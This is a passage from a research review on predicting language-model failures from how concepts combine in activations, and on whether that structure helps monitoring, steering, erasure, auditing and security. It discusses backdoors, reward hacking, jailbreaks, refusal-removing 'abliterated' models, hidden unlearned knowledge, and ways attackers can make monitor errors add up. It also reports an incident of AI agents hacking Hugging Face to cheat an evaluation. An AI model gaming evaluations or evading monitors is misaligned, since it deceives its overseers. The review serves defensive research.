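The first test used SCAN, the benchmark of commands such as "jump twice". Lu and colleagues trained transformers with ten layers and 8 to 64 dimensions on between 4 and 80 per cent of the distinct commands, always with 100,000 training examples in total. They computed the "jump" vector by averaging the activations at that word across training commands. They then ranked the test commands from most to least interference.

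They scored each ranking by the area under its precision-recall curve, which is larger when failures are nearer the top. This area is roughly the share of commands so far that failed, calculated at each failure in the list and then averaged. If only the first and third of four commands fail, the shares are 1 and 2/3, and the score is 0.83. A random order scores about the same as the overall failure rate.

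| Dimensions | Commands covered in training | Failure rate | Score of the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16% | 0.234 | 0.257 |
| 32 | 16% | 0.017 | 0.026 |
| 64 | 16% | 0.015 | 0.076 |
| 64 | 8% | 0.043 | 0.146 |

The ranking beat chance in every setting where the model got between 20 and 99 per cent of commands right, but the size of the advantage varied widely. The trend mostly persisted among commands with the same number of concepts, so length doesn't explain it. In 11 of 13 settings, interference also correlated more strongly with errors than two simple statistics did: how often the concepts appeared in training and how often they appeared together. The correlations between interference and correct answers were still modest, from −0.04 to −0.28.

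The trend was weakest for commands with only two concepts, the simplest case of the theory. In many of the errors on these commands, the model carried out "jump twice" as three jumps. It seems to confuse "twice" with "thrice", a word that isn't in the command, so a score based only on the concepts present can't detect the problem.

Lu and colleagues also tested whether the angles contain anything specific to a particular model, using 75 models trained on the same data from different random starts. A model's own angles predicted its failures better than about 55 per cent of the rankings based on other models' angles, where chance would be 50 per cent. The difference is statistically significant but small. Most of the useful information seems to be common to models trained on the same data, and a developer could predict a model's failures nearly as well with the angles from another such model.

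### Two-hop questions and misleading angles

The next test used Llama-3.2-3B and two-hop questions, mostly from Khandelwal and Pavlick's collection. For "birth year of the author of 1984", the two vectors came from the last tokens of "author of 1984" and "birth year of George Orwell". Lu and colleagues kept only questions where the model could answer both parts, so that any error would be a failure to combine them.

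The raw angles between these vectors were misleading, because activations cluster by things like the type of prompt. For example, suppose the first two entries of a vector show the content and the last two show the type of prompt. Then [1, 0, 3, 0] and [0, 1, 3, 0] have a cosine of 0.9, although their contents are perpendicular, and [1, 0, 3, 0] and [1, 0, 0, 3] have a cosine of 0.1, although their contents are identical. Lu and colleagues therefore subtracted each cluster's average from its members. If each cluster in the example has many other members whose contents cancel out, the averages are [0, 0, 3, 0] and [0, 0, 0, 3]. Subtracting them removes the 3s and changes the cosines to 0 and 1.

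Without centering, questions with more interference were slightly more likely to be answered correctly (correlation 0.178). This is an example of Simpson's paradox. Within each kind of question, more interference went with more errors, but the kinds differed in typical angle and difficulty, so pooling them hid the pattern. With centering, the correlation was −0.210, and the ranking scored 0.873 against a failure rate of 0.784.

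Lu and colleagues also sorted the questions into bins by interference and found a much stronger correlation, −0.855, between a bin's interference and its accuracy. A revised analysis found one of similar strength. But averaging within bins removes most of the differences between individual questions. For predicting a single answer, the relevant correlation is −0.210, which means that interference accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in whether the model is right. The abstract's claim that the model "reliably composes" nearly perpendicular concepts is therefore too strong.

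The method also saves little work on two-hop questions, because running "author of 1984" and "birth year of George Orwell" separately takes two runs of the model, while the combined question takes one. It still uses some results from combined questions, since Lu and colleagues chose which layer to take the vectors from by using the model's results on a validation set of 10 per cent of them.

### Facts in ten languages

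Predicting failures from structure saves work when the same concepts recur in many combinations, as facts and languages do. Lu and colleagues took a vector for each fact from an English prompt, such as "the capital of Spain is". For each of ten other languages, they collected activations from 8,000 samples of ordinary text and found a set of perpendicular directions that accounted for 99 per cent of the variation. The score measures how much the vector for the English fact overlaps with these directions, so researchers can predict a failure in Dutch without translating the question into Dutch.

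The ranking scored higher than the failure rate in all ten languages, with 0.419 against 0.219 for Dutch, 0.509 against 0.326 for Spanish, and 0.769 against 0.710 for Korean. This is the best evidence that angles can be useful in practice, because someone with a limited translation budget could find failures in Dutch considerably faster by using the ranking than by choosing facts at random.

The result is weaker evidence that the failures come from combining a fact with a language, because some facts may be harder in every language. One could check this by ranking the Dutch questions by their overlap with Korean. If that ranking predicted the Dutch failures equally well, the angle would be measuring something about the fact rather than the combination. Another useful comparison is the model's confidence in its English answer, which also requires no translation.

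Lu and colleagues first tested only the small Llama model, then added three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. On two-hop questions, the correlations were −0.146 for OLMo-7B and −0.207 for Qwen2.5-14B. On facts, the ranking beat the failure rate in 19 of 20 combinations of model and language. The exception was Chinese in Qwen2.5-14B. Lu and colleagues suggest that this model, which was trained on a lot of Chinese, may store some facts directly in Chinese instead of translating them from English. If so, the method fails there because the model isn't combining the parts the researchers assumed.

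Predicting which broad topics would be difficult, such as national capitals in Japanese, worked less consistently. More interference was associated with significantly lower accuracy in five of the ten languages.

### When overlap helps

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) show in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that overlap can also help a network, whereas the score counts all overlap as harmful. They listed which of 10,000 common words occurred in each of many Wikipedia passages, then trained small networks to compress and reconstruct these lists. Words that often occur together, such as "December" and "Christmas", ended up with similar directions, so each helped the network to recover the other.

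A network could represent two words that always appear together, such as "Christmas" and "December", with the same one-dimensional vector, [0.71]. When both are present, the activation is 1.41, and the reading for each word is 0.71 × 1.41 = 1, which is correct. There is no error even though the vectors' cosine is 1, which gives compositional interference its highest possible value for a pair. But if "Christmas" appears without "December", both readings are 0.5, so they don't show which word is present. This kind of overlap is efficient for familiar combinations but causes errors when a text breaks the usual pattern.

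*Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes incidental interference from structural interference, where features share dimensions because of real relations in the data. A tester looking for failures on untested combinations would want to separate the two. If two concepts are close together because they often occurred together in training, the combination is probably safe. The same angle is more worrying between concepts that rarely occur together. Combining the angle with a count of how often the concepts co-occur might therefore predict failures better than either measure alone.

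In the tests on OLMo and Qwen, accuracy did not rise steadily within roughly the first tenth of the two-hop ranking. Lu and colleagues suggest helpful overlap as a possible reason. This is a practical problem because a tester with a small budget would start with those questions.

Overlap can also mean that two concepts are alternatives. Stein and colleagues found that colors such as red and green overlap with each other. We know without measuring angles that an object can't be red and green all over, so a method should get no credit for predicting that such pairs combine badly. The experiments on facts and languages avoid this problem because they never pair two concepts of the same kind.

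### Other predictions from a model's internals

Most other attempts to predict generalization from a model's internals need examples of the combinations themselves. To test their theory on image models, Uselis and colleagues trained linear classifiers on a tenth of the possible combinations and tested them on unseen ones. The classifiers did better on models whose vectors were closer to a sum of one part per concept. That sum explained about 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in the relevant part of the activations, compared with 12 to 42 per cent for a random baseline. Measuring this fit can help someone choose between models, but it doesn't show which combinations a given model will get wrong.

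An and Du (2026), in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, train an operator to predict the vector for a phrase such as "jump twice" from the vectors of its parts. They call its average error the homomorphism error. In four-layer transformers, inserting meaningless words as noise into the training commands raised this error and lowered accuracy on long new commands from about 47 to 42 per cent. A curve relating error and accuracy explained 73 per cent of the variation across noise levels.

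Training the networks to reduce the error also improved accuracy, but it is unclear why, so this may not be evidence that structure causes generalization rather than merely accompanying it. An and Du define the vector for a phrase as the average of the vectors for its two parts. The operator receives both of those vectors during this training, so it could reduce the error to zero by averaging them, whatever the network had learned.

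*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) predicts whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct will answer a particular question correctly. In one task, the model must say whether an item's cost lies between two prices. The researchers find the part of the activation that carries an intermediate result, such as whether the cost is above the lower price. For a new question, they copy that part of its activation into the model's processing of questions it has already answered correctly. If the answers change as they should, the model has probably computed the intermediate result properly.

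This method gave the best predictions for 8 of 10 changes to the inputs, such as typing errors or a different currency. In one task, the model has to work out which of two people a sentence refers to. When the researchers changed the language of the names, the method scored a correct answer higher than a wrong one 99.7 per cent of the time, compared with 76.7 per cent for the model's own confidence. The method is much more accurate than the angles, but the researchers must know how the model solves the task and run the model on every question they want a prediction for.

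| Work | What it predicts | Need for combined examples |
|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Which combinations a model gets wrong | Only to choose the layer and other settings |
| Uselis and colleagues | Which image models handle new combinations best | Yes |
| An and Du | Which small networks handle new commands best | Yes |
| Huang and colleagues | Whether a model answers a given question correctly | Yes, including the question itself |

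### A version for safety

Lu and colleagues tested commands, calculations and facts, but not harmful behavior. A safety version could keep the design of the multilingual experiment and replace the facts with requests that a model should refuse. Researchers would take vectors for harmful topics from plain English requests that the model refuses, and vectors for other languages, fictional settings or programming tasks from harmless texts that it handles well. Before writing any combined prompt, they would rank the combinations by interference, using a layer and clusters chosen on other topics. They would then write several prompts for each of the top combinations and for a random sample of the rest, and count how often the model complied.

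The most important comparison would be with experienced testers who see only the names of the topics and settings and choose the combinations they expect to fail. If using the angles to choose combinations revealed failures that these testers missed, with the same number of prompts, the structure would have provided information that the testers did not get from the names.

Such a test would be harder to interpret than one about facts. Interference could stop a model from recognising that a request is dangerous, but it could also stop the model from understanding the task, so that it complies with a useless answer. Researchers would have to measure both effects. Failures may also be much rarer than in the factual tasks. If one combination in a thousand fails, researchers using a ranking that doubles the failure rate among the combinations they test would still need about 500 tests to find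 each failure.

The score is also the same for "the assistant deceives the user" and "the user deceives the assistant" unless researchers use a separate vector for each concept in each role. Because the score for three or more concepts depends only on the angles between pairs, it can miss a failure that occurs only when all of them are present.

Nobody appears to have published a test of this kind. The closest is in Huang and colleagues' study, which includes UnlearnHP, a task from research on making models behave as if they lacked certain knowledge. When the researchers rephrased the prompts, their best causal method scored a correct response above a wrong one 77 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for the model's own confidence. That difference is smaller than the variation between runs.

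## Whether structure helps monitoring, steering and security

Besides looking for failures before release, safety teams monitor models while they run, steer them, audit them and defend them against attacks. They already have simple tools for these jobs, such as probes for single concepts and classifiers trained on labelled examples. Knowing how concepts combine is useful to them only if it lets them do something they can't do with these tools, or do the same jobs better.

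### Reading who goes with what

Ordinary probes can find "Greg", "Laura", "nurse" and "physicist" in a model's activations without showing which of the two people is the nurse. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) built probes that output whole statements, such as WorksAs(Greg, nurse). They used Tulu-2-13b, a model based on Llama 2, and texts that gave two people's countries, occupations and favorite foods.

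The method begins with four probes, for names, countries, occupations and foods. Each probe has one vector for every word it can detect. It outputs the word whose vector has the largest dot product with the activation, or no word if all the dot products are low. The method then matches each country, occupation and food to a name, using the binding IDs that language models attach to related words. Sixty names and thirty occupations can form 1,800 statements, but the method needs only 90 word vectors and one matching procedure.

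The hard part is finding the directions that carry the tags. The researchers took a text about two people and two countries and moved the tags to their midpoint, so that the model could only guess who lived where. They then looked for a change x to the person's activation and a change y to the country's that would together restore the right answer. If F(x, y) is the average probability of a correct answer, the matrix they want is

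H = ∇ₓ∇ᵧF(x, y).

This second derivative measures the effect two changes have together beyond their separate effects. In one dimension, for example, F might be 0.5 + 0.4xy. Setting x to 0.5 and leaving y at 0 keeps F at 0.5, but setting both to 0.5 raises it to 0.6. Of the model's 5,120 dimensions, the 50 with the strongest effect of this kind were enough to swap the tags. The same 50 also worked for a third person, although the researchers had found them using texts about only two people.

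On texts that followed a template, each of the four word probes found the right words at least 99 per cent of the time, and the full method got all six statements right for 97 per cent of texts. When Feng and colleagues replaced these 50 directions with random ones, the probes still found the right words, but the method could no longer match the words that belonged together, and the 97 per cent fell to zero.

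They then tested whether the probes still worked when the model's answers were wrong. In one test, they preceded the text with an instruction to give the opposite answer. In another, they fine-tuned the model to answer questions about Spanish texts incorrectly, as a hidden backdoor might. The table shows how often all six statements were right.

| Text | Asking the model | Propositional probes |
|---|---|---|
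| Template | 100% | 97% |
| Short story | 93% | 55% |
| Story in Spanish | 40% | 26% |
| Template, misleading instruction | 7% | 98% |
| Short story, misleading instruction | 4% | 55% |
| Story in Spanish, misleading instruction | 6% | 24% |
| Story in Spanish, backdoor | 0% | 9% |

The 9 per cent in the last row understates how much the probes recovered. A second score divides the number of statements in both the probes' list and the correct list by the number in either. If each list has six statements and they share five, the score is 5/7, or 0.71. The probes scored 0.68 on the model with the backdoor, while the model's own answers scored 0.

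For someone who only wants to know what a text says, having a second model read it without the misleading instruction is simpler and better than using the probes. The table suggests that this would work well, since Tulu got 93 per cent of stories entirely right without the instruction. The probes are useful for finding out how the monitored model itself interpreted the text. They can help an investigator distinguish a model that misread the text from one that read it correctly but answered wrongly.

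Most of the probes' mistakes on stories seem to be in recognising words rather than in matching them. If the four word probes failed independently, all four would be right for about 68 per cent of the English stories and 35 per cent of the Spanish ones. The full method's scores are not far below that, at 55 and 26 per cent. Better labels would therefore help more than a better account of binding, at least on these texts.

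Probes that read a model's internals can also pick up errors that arise there. Feng and colleagues found that when a text described people in occupations that went against gender stereotypes, their probes were less biased than the model's answers but still biased. They conclude that stereotypes affect both how the model binds words and how it answers.

The method is far from being able to monitor for deception. It chooses from lists of 14 to 60 words, and its matching was noisy even with three people. It infers the relation from the kind of word, so it records any country it matches to Greg as the place where he lives, even if the text says he fled from it. The similarity score is also symmetric, so the score between "the assistant" and "the user" is the same whichever one is deceiving the other. Telling these two cases apart would require role binding, which Feng and colleagues suggest adding.

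### Logical rules over features

*ActivationReasoning* (Helff, Härle and colleagues, 2025) lets people write their own rules for combining concepts. It first builds a dictionary of concepts from sparse autoencoder features. A concept can be one feature, a weighted group of features, or a small decision tree that requires some features and excludes others. Each concept's detector has a threshold, chosen to maximise the average of its true positive rate (how often it is active when the concept is present) and its true negative rate (how often it is inactive when the concept is absent).

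As the model reads a text, the system records by how much each concept exceeds its threshold, either at each token or averaged over the text. It then applies rules such as

bridge AND San Francisco AND USA → Golden Gate Bridge.

The result can trigger a warning or a steering vector. A safety rule could flag slurs and demeaning stereotypes but exempt educational texts that discuss them.

Helff and colleagues tested the system on two sets of logic problems, on descriptions that replaced plain words with similes, and on BeaverTails, a collection of safe and unsafe texts. They report that it substantially outperformed the baselines on all four, and that its accuracy on multi-step deductions didn't fall as the problems got harder. The steady accuracy is partly due to the system's design, because a logic program with the right facts makes no additional errors on longer chains. The results show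 that features can supply facts to a logic program, but not that the model combines concepts by the same rules.

A rule that requires several concepts at once misses more cases but raises fewer false alarms. If three detectors each catch 95 per cent of cases and miss independently, a rule that needs all three catches 86 per cent. If each detector is wrongly active on 5 per cent of texts, also independently, all three are wrongly active on about one text in 8,000.

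The rules use AND, OR, NOT and IF–THEN, which can't express that two concepts belong to the same thing. A story about a bridge in Sydney that also mentions a flight to San Francisco in the USA contains all three parts of the rule above. Propositional probes can identify which concepts belong together, and the two methods could be combined.

Simple probes may be enough when a team already knows which behavior it is worried about. In reward hacking, a model gets a high score by cheating at a task. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes a clear internal signal that accompanies this behavior, and probes that detect it in real time with little compute. As an example of the danger, the paper cites a July 2026 incident in which hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face to find out how to get away with cheating on an evaluation. The team includes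 Usha Bhalla, Thomas Fel and Atticus Geiger, who have also studied curved concepts or binding, so they knew about the alternatives when they chose probes.

A probe can learn a distinction that depends on roles if its training examples include that distinction. For example, a team can collect examples of a model cheating and of a model reading about someone else who cheats, then train a probe to tell them apart. Structural methods should do better where nobody has such examples because the actors or the relation are new. To test this, a team could leave some combinations of actors and relations out of the probe's training data and compare the two methods on those combinations.

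### Adding two steering vectors

Developers often want to change more than one thing about a model's behavior, for instance to make it both more cautious and more concise. They can add a steering vector for each, but if the vectors overlap, each also changes the other concept.

Suppose the direction for "cautious" is [1, 0], the direction for "concise" is [0.6, 0.8], and we want to raise each by 2. Adding twice each vector gives [3.2, 1.6]. Its dot product with each direction is 3.2, so both rise by 60 per cent more than intended. Strong steering often makes a model's text incoherent. If "concise" were [−0.6, 0.8] instead, the two would partly cancel, and each would rise by only 0.8.

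Anyone who knows the angles can correct for this. If the matrix G contains the dot products between the steering vectors and t lists the changes we want, the right strengths are

s = G⁻¹t.

In the first case, this means adding 1.25 times each vector instead of 2 times. In the second, it means adding 5 times each, which makes the total change more than twice as long as the change needed to steer towards one concept. When two concepts point in nearly opposite directions, there may be no safe way to add both.

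The correction assumes that later layers read each concept along its steering vector, which may not be true. Lu and colleagues linked overlap to errors but didn't test steering. Simple addition sometimes works without any correction, as when Beaglehole and colleagues used it to get answers that were both dishonest and Shakespearean.

Knowing more about structure has improved steering in some artificial tasks. Steering along the curve that represents weekdays kept a model's outputs closer to normal than steering along a straight line did, and edits based on role binding moved words from one part of a sentence to another. Steering against a real safety problem has been less successful.

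*Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) tried to switch off backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. A backdoor is a hidden behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. Steering along a direction taken from a probe that Anthropic had recommended for detecting such models worked no better than steering in random directions, and no single change switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction made from the trigger itself worked better, but a user who suspects a backdoor usually doesn't know the trigger.

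One possible reason is that a direction can reveal a backdoor without controlling it, in line with Garg and colleagues' distinction between reading a feature and representing it. Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers, so a steering method that looks harmless on such a test may still make the model much worse to use.

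### Erasing a harmful concept

Erasure goes further than steering, since its goal is to remove a concept from the activations so that no later layer can use it, while leaving everything else intact. In *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that this is possible for linear concepts but impossible in general for nonlinear ones.

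The linear case uses a theorem by Belrose and colleagues. Let v be the activation and z a label that says whether the input is harmful. The eraser replaces v with Pv + b, and it succeeds when

P Cov(v, z) = 0,

which means that no part of the new vector rises or falls on average with the label. Suppose the first entry is 1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones, and the second describes the topic. If the two are independent, setting the first entry to 0 removes the concept and keeps the topic. No linear classifier can then do better than ignoring the activation.

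Concepts that depend on roles can easily break this method. Let the first entry be 1 if a sentence mentions the assistant first and −1 if it mentions the user first. Let the second be 1 if the sentence is active and −1 if it is passive:

- "The assistant deceived the user" is [1, 1].
- "The user was deceived by the assistant" is [−1, −1].
- "The user deceived the assistant" is [−1, 1].
- "The assistant was deceived by the user" is [1, −1].

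The assistant is the deceiver in the first two sentences and the victim in the other two. Both pairs average to [0, 0], so the covariance is already zero and the eraser changes nothing. But a single gated neuron can distinguish the pairs by multiplying the two entries. With gate weights [1, 0] and second weights [0, 1], its activations are 0.73 and 0.27 for the first two sentences and −0.27 and −0.73 for the other two.

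For such cases, Yang and colleagues state an impossibility theorem. According to the theorem, if the activations carry any information about the harmful label, the least distorting way to make them independent of it is to replace them all with their average. Since the average contains no information about the input, removing the harmful concept this way would also remove everything else the activations carry about the input.

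This is too strong as stated, and the four sentences are a counterexample. Setting the first entry to 0 leaves only whether the sentence is active or passive, which doesn't show who deceived whom. The squared distortion is 1, compared with 2 for replacing every vector with the average. A weaker conclusion still holds and is important. To hide who deceived whom, an eraser has to discard either word order or voice, and the model needs both for harmless tasks such as turning an active sentence into a passive one. How much erasing a concept damages other tasks depends on how much else the model builds from the same parts.

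Yang and colleagues also doubt linear erasure for practical reasons. Jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards, often succeeded against two existing methods of editing representations. When the researchers plotted the activations, the boundary between jailbreaks and harmless prompts looked curved.

To fix this, they change the model so that the concept becomes closer to linear. They rewrite the training data so that the model learns to name any unsafe concepts in a request, then check them, before it answers or refuses. They report that this greatly reduced successful jailbreaks, including unfamiliar kinds, while performance on mathematics and programming remained strong. But the training also teaches the model to think about safety before it answers, which could reduce jailbreaks by itself, so the result doesn't show that the simpler geometry was responsible.

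Knowing how a model composes a concept could help a safety team decide what to remove to erase it. If a model computes "assistant as deceiver" from word order and grammatical voice, removing the result from one layer isn't enough, because a later neuron can compute it again. The team would have to intervene after the last layer that can do so, or also remove the information about word order and voice.

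### Auditing with individual neurons

Auditors can also start from a model's neurons, many of which add a recognisable concept to the residual stream. In their second post on neurons, Shone and Dunlap compare neurons with the usual tools on several safety tasks. An AI agent or a simple similarity search chooses the neurons for each concept, using the passages that activate each neuron most, automated descriptions, and the words the neuron makes more likely, so nobody has to label examples or train a dictionary.

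Neurons chosen this way generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did. A team that has good examples of a danger should therefore train a classifier. Neurons are more useful when a team needs to detect a new danger before it has collected examples.

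To audit a fine-tuned model, Shone and Dunlap compare each of its neurons with the same neuron in the original model. They applied this to models whose fine-tuning had given them backdoors, broad misalignment, or traits transmitted through seemingly unrelated data. They found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining, and the comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviors from the weights. This is an advantage over methods that need the right prompt, because a backdoor may never appear in conversation. Natural language autoencoders can also find hidden motives, but only from activations, so the auditor first has to run the model on a text that makes it represent the motive.

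The reuse of functions is evidence that parts keep their meaning when a model learns something new, which is one condition for systematic composition. But reuse alone doesn't establish a rule for combining those parts. An auditor who saw that fine-tuning had strengthened neurons for "password" and "helpful" might still have to work out what the model now does with the two.

Shone and Dunlap's most worrying result concerns unlearning, training meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge. They studied public models trained by various methods to forget material on cyberattacks. The models scored worse on questions about it, but most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Where unlearning generalised beyond the training texts, it seemed to work like a backdoor, with a hazardous topic triggering a bad answer.

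A test that only counts correct answers can't distinguish hidden knowledge from missing knowledge. The difference matters most for open models, because anyone with the weights can change or remove the part that hides the knowledge. Here, auditors learned something by looking inside the model that they could not have learned from the standard test.

Removing knowledge from a model can be hard even after finding the relevant features. In earlier work summarised by MATS, a research and education programme, researchers tried to make a model unlearn topics by intervening on sparse autoencoder features. Setting the features to zero was ineffective, so they had to use negative values. Intervening on several features at once could remove several topics, but the side effects were similar to or larger than those of an existing fine-tuning method.

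### Many small overlaps

Interference can also explain some attacks. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, often too little for a person to notice, to make a network get it wrong. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) proposes that such alterations work by adding up many small overlaps between features.

On ordinary inputs, the overlaps have mixed signs and mostly cancel. An attacker looks for an input on which they all add up in the same direction. No single feature has to change much, which would explain why the alteration can be hard to see.

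Gorton and Lewis report that reducing superposition in small networks made them more robust, and that training the networks to resist attacks reduced superposition. They also found the second effect in a larger image-recognition network. This is good evidence that superposition makes the small networks vulnerable, because they could change either property and measure the effect on the other. In the larger network, training against attacks might have reduced superposition for some other reason. The explanation also fits poorly with Cammarata's claim that image networks have little superposition among their neurons, since these networks are easy to fool. Both could be right if the superposition that makes networks vulnerable is not among neurons.

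Small errors in monitoring may not stay small. Labels may be accurate on every ordinary input, and their errors may look like harmless noise, but an attacker can make those errors point the same way so that they add up. A probe has the same weakness as the model it monitors, because it also reads a weighted sum.

The small effects of individual training examples can also add up. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali et al., 2026) showed that subsets of ordinary fine-tuning data can give a model a preference or a persona that no single example expresses. Each example moves the model slightly in many directions. If 10,000 examples each move it by 0.001 along one of these directions, forward or backward at random, the typical total is 0.1. If they all move it the same way, the total is 10, a hundred times as much.

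Translation and labelling help little here. A reviewer could read all 10,000 examples, describe each correctly and find nothing wrong, because the behavior comes only from their combined effect. Since the effects add, one possible defence is to estimate how far each example moves a model towards a behavior and sum the estimates over the whole dataset before training. A developer would still have to decide which behaviors to check for. Of the uses of structure discussed so far, this one depends most directly on knowing the rule of combination, which is simple addition.

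### Whether the same knowledge helps attackers

A method that finds weaknesses in a model's safeguards helps both people who want to repair them and people who want to get past them. In *Our Approach to Safety at Goodfire*, McGrath presents feature steering as a way to find a model's vulnerabilities and says that a company selling such tools has a responsibility to prevent their misuse.

People have already used the simplest kind of structural knowledge to remove models' refusals. They relied on researchers' finding that a single direction largely controls whether many models refuse a request. Harabor and colleagues count more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated", the usual term for this alteration, in their names. Individuals uploaded most of them, and some of the models have been downloaded millions of times. Researchers also use such models to test safeguards, but anyone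 can use them for harmful requests.

A full theory of composition would probably add little to this danger, since one vector is already enough to remove refusals from many open models. A ranking of untested combinations likely to get past safeguards could add more, because it would save work for attackers as well as testers. The ranking might also transfer to a model whose weights are secret. Lu and colleagues' rankings largely transferred between small transformers trained on the same data, but nobody knows whether this holds for large models from different companies.

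Whether attackers or developers benefit more depends largely on whether the developer can still change the model. Before release, the developer can compute the ranking first, test the worst combinations and retrain. The developer of a closed model can also keep its activations private and continue to repair it after release. Once an open model's weights are public, the developer can't repair the copies people have already downloaded, so a newly discovered weakness helps attackers permanently. It is therefore best to look for weaknesses in open models before release. It also makes sense to publish general methods and defences but withhold lists of specific failures until developers have had time to respond, as security researchers commonly do with software flaws.
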